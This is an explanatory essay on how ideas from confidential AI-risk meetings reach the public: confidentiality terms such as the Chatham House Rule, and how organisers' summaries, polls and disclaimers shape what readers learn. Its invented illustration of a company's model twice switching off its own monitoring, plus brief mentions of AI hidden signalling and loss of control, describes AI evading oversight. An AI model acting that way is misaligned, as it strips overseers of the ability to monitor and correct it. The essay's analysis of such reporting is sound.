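# How Ideas from Confidential AI Risk Meetings Enter the Public Record

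## Closed meetings on AI risk and what their rules allow people to repeat

Researchers, company executives and officials discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence both in public and in closed, invitation-only meetings whose rules limit what guests may repeat outside. The public learns about these meetings from accounts by hosts, guests and journalists. How much an account can include depends first on what the guests agreed to keep confidential.

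On 17 September 2026 King Charles III gathered about 30 AI executives, policymakers and researchers at Dumfries House in Scotland. Two people had told Politico about the plan on condition of anonymity. Before the event, The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* pointed out that only one of them had named any guests. By then the hosts had published no agenda or attendee list and had not promised a summary. A royal official told Politico that the King wanted to listen and encourage debate, and would not offer his own views.

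More came out afterwards than the official's forecast suggested. The Royal Family published the full text of the King's speech, in which he called the development of AI "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the palace also said delegates had considered whether shared principles could guide the use of AI, and that the executives made no public commitments. *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke after the King and repeated his own argument that responsibility for safe deployment lies with individual companies. An outsider can therefore check the speech word for word and knows where one or two guests stood, but has little information about the discussion itself beyond the host's description of its topic.

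The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs private discussions on international affairs, facilitated the talks. Its usual terms would explain the gap. The Ditchley Foundation (2025) told participants in an early 2025 conference on AI that they could use the substance of what they heard but could never tell an outsider who had said it. The same rule applied to conversation outside the formal sessions, and nobody would record the discussions. If the guests at Dumfries House accepted those terms, they may repeat the arguments made there but may not say who made them.

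### Kinds of closed meeting

Many closed meetings on AI risk are expert workshops. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together around 40 people from AI laboratories, evaluation organisations and policy institutions. They discussed the access that outside evaluators, regulators and researchers need to the most advanced models, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. Some larger gatherings are only partly closed. The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, admits people, including journalists, by invitation or application. The announcement of the 2025 edition, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), promised one track of talks under the Chatham House Rule so that speakers could "go beyond their public positions".

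Diplomats use the term "track two" for unofficial talks in which people from rival states meet without negotiating for their governments. The term is now used in AI too, as in *Track II Diplomacy for AI Global Safety*, a report from a meeting on catastrophic AI risks. Scientists from Chinese and Western institutions also meet directly, including at an exchange on AI safety in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote up the results in *Singapore Consensus 2026*.

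Companies and governments also meet privately. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies had lunch with President Trump at the White House. *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Trump held a press briefing with them afterwards, which gave the public an official account the same day. Other private meetings may leave no public account. *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had a private dinner with Trump shortly before the lunch and declined to discuss the dinner.

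### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known terms for such meetings come from the Royal Institute of International Affairs, usually called Chatham House after its London home. Chatham House publishes its Rule as a single sentence: "When a meeting, or part thereof, is held under the Chatham House Rule ..." Participants may therefore repeat what they heard, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of anyone who attended, whether or not that person spoke.

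Chatham House adopted the Rule in 1927 and refined it in 1992 and 2002. The current wording is much more recent than 1927, although Chatham House's *Our history* prints it beside that year. A March 2001 printout of the Rule from Chatham House's website (Chatham House, 2001) includes a further condition, which barred people from mentioning that the information came from a Chatham House meeting. The current text lacks this condition, so the 2002 revision probably removed it.

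Some organisations still post the older, stricter version of the Rule, as the Estonian defence think tank ICDS does in *The Chatham House Rule*. A guest who writes "at a workshop in Berkeley last week, somebody argued that..." follows the current Rule but breaks the older one, so two people can both believe they are following the Rule and disagree about whether they may mention the workshop.

Under the Chatham House Rule, a guest may use an argument, figure or forecast from the meeting in an article, lecture or social media post. *Chatham House Rule explained* (2017), a public relations consultant's guide, calls it a common error to think that nobody may report the content. The International Committee of the Red Cross encouraged guests at a meeting under the Rule to tweet about it, as long as they did not identify a speaker "directly or indirectly". Its instructions, in *Symposium on Cybersecurity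 & Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (2022), also allowed guests to photograph the slides and venue, but required participants' explicit consent for photographs of them.

The ban on revealing a speaker's affiliation matters as much as the ban on revealing names, because "a researcher at Google DeepMind" greatly narrows down who the speaker could be. The ban also covers indirect clues. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), which reproduces Chatham House's answers to common questions for the association's own conference, says nothing should identify "either explicitly or implicitly, who said what". Even so, the rule may not protect people well in a small field, where colleagues may recognise one another's opinions.

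The rules on disclosing who attended cause the most confusion. In the same set of answers, Chatham House allows organisers to name speakers when they publicise a meeting but tells them not to circulate the participant list beyond the participants. Practice varies widely, and the Bilderberg Meeting, an annual gathering of politicians and business leaders, publishes the names of its participants. Its 2025 meeting had AI on the agenda and held all discussions under the Rule, Polskie Radio reported.

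The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant attended several events under the Rule and found that a significant number of the people he asked did not know it covered attendance. In *On the Chatham House Rule*, he admits breaking this part many times, once by forwarding to his wife a logistics email that showed every recipient's address. He proposed keeping attendance secret only for those who ask. Some readers replied that he was taking the Rule more literally than was intended. Another argued that if careful guests stay silent and careless ones talk, the public hears about a meeting mainly from people who do not take its rules seriously. That commenter drew only on personal experience, but the effect is plausible and would affect every account that depends on a guest's willingness to talk.

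The Rule leaves other matters open:

- **A guest's own remarks.** *Chatham House Rule explained* treats these as an exception, so that you may name yourself as the source of what you said. The Rule's one sentence contains no such exception, and a guest who uses it also discloses that he or she attended.
- **Recording.** The Rule does not mention it. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, held closed sessions in Athens under the Rule and transcribed them before anonymising and analysing the contents. Ditchley's terms would have ruled this out.
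- **Exact words.** "Information" could mean the gist of a remark or the remark itself. The ICRC let guests quote as long as they attached no name, while other hosts ask the speaker first.

Organisers also use the name loosely. According to the listing for *AI Insiders* (2025), an event in San Francisco for 150 guests, the organisers would film and photograph it under the Rule. Publishing pictures of guests' faces would reveal who attended.

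### Who enforces it

Chatham House can punish a breach of its Rule at its own events. Under its *Code of conduct*, senior staff review complaints, and the chief executive may end a membership immediately. The member then has 21 working days to appeal. Guests who are not members risk only losing future invitations. Under the code, organisers are also supposed to read the Rule out in full or send it to everyone in advance, and to record in writing that it applies.

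Chatham House's penalties don't apply to most meetings on AI risk, because it accepts no responsibility for breaches at events it does not host. Any group may adopt the Chatham House Rule without asking, and many that do have no penalties of their own. Chatham House explained in 2001 that in such cases the Rule depends on people seeing it as "morally binding". Organizers of an AI workshop can refuse to invite someone again, which is a real penalty in a small field, but only if they find out who talked.

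### Other terms of confidentiality

People use "off the record" to mean different things, so participants cannot tell from the phrase alone what they may repeat. Chatham House treats it as stricter than the Rule and defines it to mean that nobody may use the information for publication. Others use it for milder terms. Murray Newlands, who hosts dinners for executives in Silicon Valley, opens them by forbidding guests to record, attribute comments publicly, post another guest's comments online or share confidential information outside the room. *What I’ve Learned From Running Executive Dinners in Silicon Valley* calls these terms "off the record", but a guest could apparently still write about a general idea heard at the table. The Next Web also described Ditchley's discussions as off the record, although Ditchley lets participants use the substance.

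Four further arrangements are common:

- **Background.** A journalist may publish what a source says and may describe the source only in words that the two have agreed, such as "a person at an AI company".
- **Consent to each quotation.** The speaker approves the particular words before anyone prints them. Hosts can add this to the Rule, as Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) did for a series of AI workshops, quoting only remarks whose speakers had explicitly agreed.
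- **Embargo.** The recipient may publish everything, but only after a set time.
- **Non-disclosure agreement.** This is a contract, so a person who breaks it may face a claim in court as well as a host's displeasure. It can cover the information itself, whoever repeats it, though many countries' laws protect some disclosures of wrongdoing.

An invented remark shows how much these terms differ. Suppose Joan Petrie, a safety researcher at the fictional company Halden AI, tells a workshop of 40 people, "Our new model switched off its own monitoring twice last month, and we haven't told the board."

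| Terms | What a person who heard the remark could publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | The full quotation, with Petrie's name and employer |
| Chatham House Rule | "One participant at a recent workshop said that a company's new model had twice switched off its own monitoring, and that the company had not told its board." |
| Background | The same facts from "a researcher at an AI company", if Petrie agreed to that description |
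| Off the record, as Chatham House defines it | Nothing |
| Consent to each quotation | Nothing until Petrie approves the words; then those words, with or without her name as she chooses |
| Embargo until Monday | Nothing before Monday; the full quotation from then on |
| Non-disclosure agreement covering the incident | Nothing, unless Halden gives permission or the law protects the disclosure |

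The Rule requires the writer to leave out Halden's name as well as Petrie's. Guests may use the information they hear, including the company's identity, but hardly anyone outside Halden could have known about the incident, so naming the company would reveal the speaker's affiliation. The published version therefore reports the alarming fact without the detail anyone would need to check it.

### Faithfulness and attributability

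Faithfulness is how well an account matches the meeting, and it has four parts. The simplest is accuracy. A summary that changes Petrie's "twice" to "repeatedly" is inaccurate. A summary that leaves out the fact that the board did not know is incomplete. An account can also be accurate in every sentence and still give a view the wrong weight. If the other 39 guests spent the day on export controls and nobody took up Petrie's remark, a report that opens with it misrepresents the workshop.

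The fourth part is origin, meaning whether the content came from the meeting. *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), a summary of an executive workshop in July 2026, begins by describing AI policy as a crisis marked by existential threat. A note above the text explains that this framing is largely that of the academy that ran the workshop, taken from its own presentations and supporting materials. Without the note, readers would probably attribute the framing to the workshop's guests.

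A claim is attributable if a reader can tell who is responsible for it. Three different people may be involved: the speaker who said it in the room, the author who wrote it down, and the endorser who stands behind it, whether or not they said it first. In the example, the speaker is Petrie, and the Rule conceals her identity. *Next Steps* (Dunn, 2026), part of a report on a meeting about AI and young people at the British conference centre Wilton Park, has a named author, and Wilton Park adds that its reports reflect the personal interpretations of their rapporteurs, the people who write up the discussion. Casper and Mindermann list Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, with a notice that contributors' views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. A reader who cites the document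 as Berkeley's position therefore wrongly treats the university as an endorser.

What guests hear in closed meetings reaches the public by six main routes. Hosts publish reports that summarise the discussion without tying remarks to named speakers. Hosts or researchers poll the invitees or release memos they wrote. Participants agree on joint statements, sets of principles and open letters. Individual participants write essays, give talks and post their notes. Journalists report what they heard in the room or what guests told them later. Book authors reconstruct scenes from interviews and documents, sometimes years afterwards, and readers can occasionally check those scenes against emails and testimony released in court cases.

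## Summary reports written by the organisers

The organisers who write the report on a closed meeting usually also choose the guests and the questions, so they influence the discussion before it starts. Outsiders can rarely compare the report with the discussion, but they can look at how the organisers produced the report and work out where a claim probably came from.

A workshop on using AI to automate AI research offers good material for this, because its organisers named many of the people involved and described their disagreements in detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held the workshop behind closed doors over a day and a half in July 2025. Guests came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They discussed how much of the work of improving AI systems the systems themselves could take over.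 They also considered whether this might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a more capable successor at a growing pace. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported five takeaways the following January:

1. Automated AI research could bring "major strategic surprise". Experts disagree on how likely the extreme scenarios are, but these are possible and justify preparation now.
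2. Leading AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, often with models that they have not yet released.
3. Experts disagree about how fast automation will go and how much it will change, and new data may not settle the argument.
4. Better indicators of progress would still be valuable.
5. Carefully designed transparency measures could improve access to this information, which now depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

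To get from a discussion to a list like this, hosts set an agenda, take notes or make a transcript, sort the material into themes and draft a text. They may ask participants to check the draft, and they often add a disclaimer before they publish. A remark can change at each step. The remark by Joan Petrie, the invented researcher of the previous section, might develop as follows:

| Stage | The remark at this stage |
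|---|---|
| Speech | "Our new model switched off its own monitoring twice last month, and we haven't told the board." |
| Notes | Halden: model turned off monitoring x2, board doesn't know |
| Sorting | One of five notes under the heading "Weak oversight inside companies" |
| Draft | "Several participants described weak oversight inside AI companies. In one case, a model had disabled its own monitoring." |
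| Review | "Several participants described weak oversight inside AI companies." |
| Executive summary | "Oversight inside AI companies is weak." |

During review, Petrie asked the drafters to cut the second sentence because her colleagues would have recognised the incident. Each change is defensible on its own, but the final sentence covers the whole industry, has no identifiable source and leaves out the one fact a regulator would have wanted to follow up.

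### The agenda

In October 2023 St George's House, a centre for private consultations at Windsor Castle, held a two-day meeting on AI with four working groups, on misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and regulation. Its report on the meeting, *AI – Threats and Opportunities* (2023), begins by acknowledging that the framework for discussion "consciously omitted" existential risk and bias. It ends with "broad agreement" that short-term risks deserve immediate focus. People who had just spent two days on short-term risks were likely to agree on that, so their agreement is poor evidence of how they would have ranked the risks left off the agenda.

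The same report still states flatly that human misuse of AI is a greater existential risk than an out-of-control machine intelligence. Since the topic was not on the agenda, a reader cannot tell whether a working group debated the comparison, one guest made it in passing or the rapporteur added it. Without the opening admission, the report would look like evidence that 30-odd experts had considered the danger of losing control of AI and found it minor.

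Hosts can also build their own position into the question. The Future Society helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, a campaign for governments to agree on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should permit. Three months later it organised the Athens Roundtable, a conference held that year in London. In one closed session, it asked 76 experts from 16 countries which AI risks should never be permitted. Its summary of the session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, records many obstacles to enforcing red lines. Guests worried, for example, about arbitrary thresholds and about bans that would restrict children's freedom of expression. The summary mentions nobody who thought that red lines were the wrong approach altogether. Perhaps no such person attended, or the question left little room for that objection.

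### Notes and transcripts

Somebody then has to record what people say. Toner and colleagues do not explain how they did this at the CSET workshop. Taking notes is the simplest method, but note-takers cannot keep up when several people talk quickly, and they write down mainly what they understand and expect to need. Their notes tend to capture conclusions better than the reasoning behind them.

The Future Society instead worked from anonymised transcripts, which it analysed using a software platform called deliberAIde. People Powered's *How Germany's most forested district uses participatory planning and AI* describes an early trial of the same platform at public planning meetings in 2024. Staff put a laptop in the middle of each table and asked everyone for consent. The software turned speech into text as people talked and removed names, addresses and numbers, and no audio remained once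 the discussion ended. Language models then summarised the transcripts and grouped similar ideas. A long discussion could produce one or two hundred ideas. Staff could also ask which questions had gone unanswered and which topics had come up more than once.

The software sometimes misheard people, mostly in large rooms with background noise and several voices at once. An official who ran the trial did not mind, because the district needed only the main points. Staff also took notes by hand and pinned coloured cards to boards as before, which they could compare with the software's version. Small errors matter more in a discussion of AI risk, where mishearing "can" as "can't" reverses a claim about what a model is able to do. If the organisers have erased the audio, nobody can correct the mistake later.

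Software that anonymises a transcript may remove the labels that separate one speaker from another, as well as the names. A reader then cannot tell whether ten remarks came from one guest or from ten. The Future Society does not explain whether its transcripts kept such labels, or how it divided the analysis between staff and software.

A transcript with consistent labels could support much better reports than hosts now publish. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* describes using language models to reconstruct how each delegate's views developed from transcripts of an in-person assembly. Organisers sometimes make claims of this kind without showing evidence. According to Fathom, guests at the 2026 Ashby Workshops began an exercise on mass job losses thinking about unemployment insurance and retraining, and left asking what people's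 participation in the economy is for. That may well be true of some guests, but a labelled transcript would show how many, and whether anyone moved in the other direction.

### Sorting the material into themes

Sorting a long discussion under headings makes it easier to read, but it can also change how prominent an idea looks. The Future Society arranged the red lines from its session under seven headings, including loss of control, cyberattacks and control of critical infrastructure. A ban on AI systems communicating through hidden signals appears under all three of those headings. Guests in three different conversations may have proposed it independently, which would suggest wide interest in the idea, or the organisers may have placed a single proposal under three headings. The published text does not show which happened.

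The drafters of the CSET report faced a harder problem, because their guests disagreed about almost everything that would happen next. Participants with strong views fell roughly into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards full automation and extremely capable systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues noticed that people kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works, so they set out four such pictures:

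- **Explosion.** AI takes over a growing share of research and multiplies researchers' productivity, first by a fifth, later tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. Faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over a growing share here too, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** Computer scientists use this name for the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once other parts hold it back. On this view AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while humans still have to devise research programmes, and their pace limits the whole.
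- **Expanding pie.** Automation keeps creating a need for new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

Toner and colleagues add that either group can explain away evidence against its view. For example, one side saw AI models' trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other saw a fault in the software tools around the models that better tools would soon fix. This part of the report is the most useful to an outsider because it records the reasons for the disagreement, which a simple tally of optimists and sceptics would have left out.

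It still leaves out the guests without strong views, who may have been a handful or the majority. The division into two groups may also partly reflect a debate already in print. As examples of the two positions, the report cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects slower change. Authors of both works took part in the project. Readers therefore cannot be sure how far the two groups were a finding of the workshop and how far they repeated a debate between people whose positions were well known.

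### Drafting

Drafters often add material that dates from after the meeting. Toner and colleagues cite OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which its chief executive announced three months after the workshop. They also discuss a new OpenAI benchmark and state in a note that it came out between the workshop and the report. Under the heading "Red lines discussed by participants", The Future Society mentions a formal investigation by the European Commission into sexualised deepfakes of children and links to a press release from 2026, although the session took place in December 2025. Such additions make a report more useful, but a reader who wants to know what the participants knew and argued at the time needs a note like the one on the benchmark.

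Delay can also leave the original material out of date. The CSET report appeared six months after the conversations it describes, and the use of AI can change a lot in that time. Fathom reports that Anthropic told guests at the Ashby Workshops that its AI model Claude now did 100% of the company's coding, up from 40–60% five months earlier.

Drafters also choose which individual remarks to include. The CSET report includes two anecdotes from the workshop without naming the speakers. In one, "a highly successful machine learning researcher" said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. In the other, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. The drafters presumably chose these anecdotes because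 they are concrete and vivid, but both describe large gains. Readers cannot tell from the report whether guests also told stories about AI tools wasting their time.

Toner and colleagues rely more heavily on a sentence about private conversations. They first quote a company's published account of its staff's heavy use of AI tools, then add that private conversations, including some at the workshop, confirm this use as "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". People speaking in confidence have less reason to advertise, so their testimony adds something to a company's blog post. But Toner and colleagues do not say how many people told them this, or whether those people worked for the same companies that had published the claims. If they did, the confirmation would be less independent than it sounds.

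The conversations are also better evidence of whether engineers use AI tools every day than of how much time the tools save. An engineer knows whether colleagues use a tool daily, and the figure that Anthropic gave at the Ashby Workshops fits what the CSET guests described. Time saved is harder to judge from experience. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down, and they warn elsewhere that researchers' subjective impressions can mislead.

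Fathom quoted two people at the Ashby Workshops with their consent. One said the public should hear more about "how crazy fast this feels" from the inside, and the other said worker anxiety was "through the roof". Consent makes the quotations more likely to be accurate, because the speakers had a chance to object, but it also lets speakers block quotations they dislike. A guest will more readily approve a lively general remark than an admission that embarrasses an employer, so the quotations in such a report probably make the discussion look less contentious than it was. Fathom did not name the speakers, so readers cannot ask them what they meant.

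Fathom's own views enter through its recommendations. The first recommendation is to build independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments would license to audit AI models. Fathom has a website devoted to this idea. The Future Society's account of its London session describes guests discussing the same proposal and links to Fathom's website. A reader who sees the proposal in both reports could easily conclude that two separate groups of experts had arrived at it.

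Even an honest note about the host's influence may not be enough for readers to separate the host's views from the participants'. *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis*, the summary of the July 2026 workshop, includes such a note, but only two of its ten points mention participants. In one, participants choose "power and sovereignty" as the most urgent of five groups of policy problems. In the other, somebody challenges them to draw up a 90-day action plan. The other eight points are claims about AI with no indication of who made them, so readers can't tell which ones to treat with caution.

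### Review, authorship and disclaimers

Participants who check a draft can correct errors and restore qualifications that the drafters dropped. They can also remove whatever might embarrass them. A long round of comments tends to leave only statements that nobody objects to, and outsiders do not see what was removed.

The CSET report has 14 named authors, six of whom are marked with an asterisk as co-organisers of the workshop, lead drafters or both. The acknowledgements thank six other participants who "contributed greatly to the discussion" but could not take part in the writing. Readers can therefore tell who is responsible for the text and that the six people acknowledged have not endorsed it, but not how many others attended.

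The authors also differ from the workshop's participants. CSET describes a meeting with participants from leading AI companies, yet only one of the 14 author biographies names a large AI company, Microsoft. Most of the others belong to think tanks and research organisations. Company employees may have found it harder to get permission to sign, so people outside the companies wrote most of an account of what happens inside them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is an author of the report, while Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is one of the six people thanked. Kapoor's view still reached the text through two of its three diagrams, which the drafters adapted from a post of his. He and others later published an essay on where the two camps agree.

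The Future Society lists no individual authors for its account of the red-lines session and does not mention asking the 76 guests to review it. Instead, it states in a disclaimer that the red lines and recommendations "do not represent full consensus among participants", but are ideas that came up and "gathered notable support" in group discussions. This places them between one person's suggestion and a position that everyone shares, which is sensible for a meeting that took no votes and more honest than calling everything a conclusion.

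The Future Society does not specify how much support counted as notable, whether a person or the software made that judgement, or which ideas failed to qualify. The guests worked in smaller groups, so many of them may never have heard a particular proposal. If there were eight tables of nine or ten people, a proposal backed by only six people, all at one table, would have had a clear majority there but the support of about 8% of the session. It would be particularly useful to know whether the supporters of a proposed ban on AI systems that update themselves while running included anyone from the companies that would have to comply.

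The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. Further on, The Future Society reports "strong consensus" on compulsory independent testing of models before release. In the closing pages, it presents the red lines as a sign of "growing global consensus" that some uses of AI are incompatible with human safety. The views of 76 people whom a campaigning organisation invited to discuss red lines are not good evidence of a global consensus. The disclaimer in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, about a parallel session with 36 experts from 12 countries, drops the word "full" and denies any consensus. It is impossible to tell whether the two groups differed in how far they agreed or two drafters chose slightly different words.

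### Publication and shortening

Many readers see only the report's takeaways, which CSET reproduces on the report's web page without the biographies or the anecdotes. In the body of the report, Toner and colleagues write that participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is and how highly to rank it among the risks of AI. They also describe "broad consensus" that it is possible and that it justifies preparation now. The first takeaway omits the disagreement about ranking and attributes the one about likelihood to "experts" in general. It also makes the call for preparation directly, without attributing it to the participants: "This warrants preparatory action now."

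The Future Society's shortest version, a web article about the whole conference called *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), omits more. It names five groups of risks that participants discussed as possible red lines, but leaves out loss of control and human rights, which both have long sections in the full account. The article introduces its list with "including", so it is not false, but somebody researching attitudes to loss of control could conclude that the subject had not come up. The article also omits the note about the lack of full consensus.

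St George's House gave the text of its report to ChatGPT, asked for a summary of about 200 words and printed the unedited answer below the original, so readers can check this kind of shortening for themselves. ChatGPT left out the admission that existential risk and bias were not on the agenda, which is arguably the most important fact for interpreting everything else. It also said that the misinformation group recommends a cross-party manifesto on AI, whereas in the original one item the group offers is for an AI centre in Cambridge to suggest one. Today's models are much better and would probably avoid the second mistake. The first was a choice about what deserved space, and a human editor in a hurry could easily have made it too.

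### Words in place of numbers

Organisers usually describe support for an idea with words such as "several" and "most". The CSET and London reports use a whole range of them:

| Source | Wording | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues | "several attendees" | AI systems might pursue goals that nobody wanted them to have |
| Toner and colleagues | "most workshop attendees" | Companies will use AI more and more in AI research |
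| Toner and colleagues | "broad consensus" | An intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparation now |
| The Future Society | "notable support" | The red lines in the report |
| The Future Society | "strong consensus" | Independent outsiders should have to test models before release |

Words such as "most" and "consensus" are vague in a summary report. If 30 people attend a workshop, "most" could mean anything from 16 to 29 of them, or it could mean most of the people who spoke. If ten guests discussed a question and six agreed, a drafter might honestly write that most participants held the view, although those six made up a fifth of the room. A host may also infer "consensus" from the absence of objections. People stay silent when they agree, but also when they are tired, know little about the subject or work for an employer whose position differs from their own.

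A count would show how many people held a view, out of how many, and how many had no opinion. It would also show the size of the minority, which matters a great deal for risk. If 25 of 30 experts consider a catastrophe very unlikely and five consider it probable, "most experts think it unlikely" is accurate but leaves out the five experts a policymaker most needs to hear about.

The Chatham House Rule allows organisers to publish total scores, since a total identifies nobody. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a workshop under the Rule at which 14 experts assessed possible projects for making AI more secure. They received background material and a first list of projects beforehand, added their own ideas, and then independently rated every project for importance before explaining their reasoning to one another in small groups. This order matters because ratings given after a discussion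 partly measure who argued best. A table of participants shows that eight of the 14 worked on cybersecurity and AI, which helps readers judge whose priorities the scores reflect. However, 14 invited people are a small group, and they started from a list that the organisers had written.

CSET seems to have had similar information and published little of it. Its guests generated and ranked indicators that could show how far AI research has been automated. The report lists only 14 of them, marking six as especially valuable and six as especially easy to collect; three have both marks. It gives no scores, and it is unclear whether the marks reflect the guests' ranking or the drafters' judgement.

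Organisers have a reason to be cautious about publishing detailed figures. At a small workshop, a breakdown by employer might reveal that both guests from AI companies opposed a proposal, and anyone who knew the guest list would then know how those two people voted. Overall totals carry much less of this risk, and they would also discourage readers from treating a host's impression of the group's views as a measurement.

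### Earlier reports from Asilomar and Oxford

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, 19 of whom met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The meeting was by invitation, but the published record mentions no confidentiality rule, and IJCAI (2009), the programme of a large AI conference, announced a session that July at which panellists would present highlights. The panel had talked by email and phone for months before it met, so its conclusions did not come from Asilomar alone. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion. They gave no numbers,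 but noted that some panellists wanted more research on the idea of an intelligence explosion. The text was an interim report, and was still called one when a book reprinted it in 2012. The chairs later remembered the panel with different emphases. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years afterwards, Selman recalled that members had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled their optimism about the value of AI and did not mention their scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

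*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the best-known early report on its subject, has a clearer origin in a closed meeting. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, chaired a workshop in Oxford under the Chatham House Rule on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practicable, in order to focus the report. The authors drew on notes from the discussions and on their own research before and after the event, and sent a draft to every attendee and to outside experts. An appendix describes this process and lists 36 participants, but omits the results of the vote. The authors warn that not all participants necessarily endorse all the findings. They occasionally attribute an opinion to the workshop, such as its "substantial skepticism" about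 proving mathematically that an AI system will behave as intended, but for most of the report readers cannot separate the workshop from the later research. Only 16 of the 26 authors are among the 36 listed participants, yet Vice reported on the day of publication that a group of 26 leading AI researchers had met in Oxford.

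## Polls and memos of the people invited

A poll replaces the "most participants" of a summary report with a count. The hosts send their guests a questionnaire, promise not to reveal who gave which answer, and publish the totals. Answering doesn't commit guests to a shared text, unlike the vote that guests took on the Asilomar Principles for AI in 2017. Researchers also use this method outside meetings to learn what people in sensitive jobs think. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, kept all answers confidential and published only totals and a few unattributed quotations. In that poll, 72% of respondents ranked adversaries' misuse of AI among the three greatest threats to US national security. That is about 80 people, based on the 111 respondents that Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners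 and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

People repeat figures more readily than paragraphs because figures fit in headlines and readers can compare them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group's 2016 survey of AI researchers was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. But people can easily repeat a figure without the question that produced it. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of a long-running panel of AI experts, put the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23%. A reader who checked the full report objected that this summary had probably misreported the answers, which someone who saw only the figure could not have noticed.

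### The Summit on Existential Security survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs an invitation-only Summit on Existential Security for people who work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers polled the attendees. They later published the answers of the 59 respondents who consented, with selected unsigned comments. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the text, and the organisers said they had checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

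| Question | Published answers |
|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%; answers ranged from 5% to 95% |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Median 2033, mean 2034; answers ranged from 2027 to 2045 |
| More or less effort on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | 43 of 59 wanted more or much more |
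| More or less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend | A slight lean towards less: an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2 |
| Fields that most need significantly more resources (up to three choices) | Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy led; 15% chose technical safety research |

The question behind the 25% covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause and does not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not call it disempowerment if AI systems ran things but human preferences still shaped the outcome. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The median therefore combines estimates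 of different events, and a newspaper that reported "experts see a 25% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" would be wrong about both the cause and the outcome.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Those roles include builders and barbers, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

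The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two questions sound nearly identical.

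The questions about effort had a different weakness. The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each risk "on the current margin". A commenter pointed out that some people would assume a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others would assume a growing budget and vote for more of everything. The slight lean against work on misaligned AI could mean that respondents thought this work was overfunded, or only that they thought other work was more neglected. That lean came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

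### What the memos add

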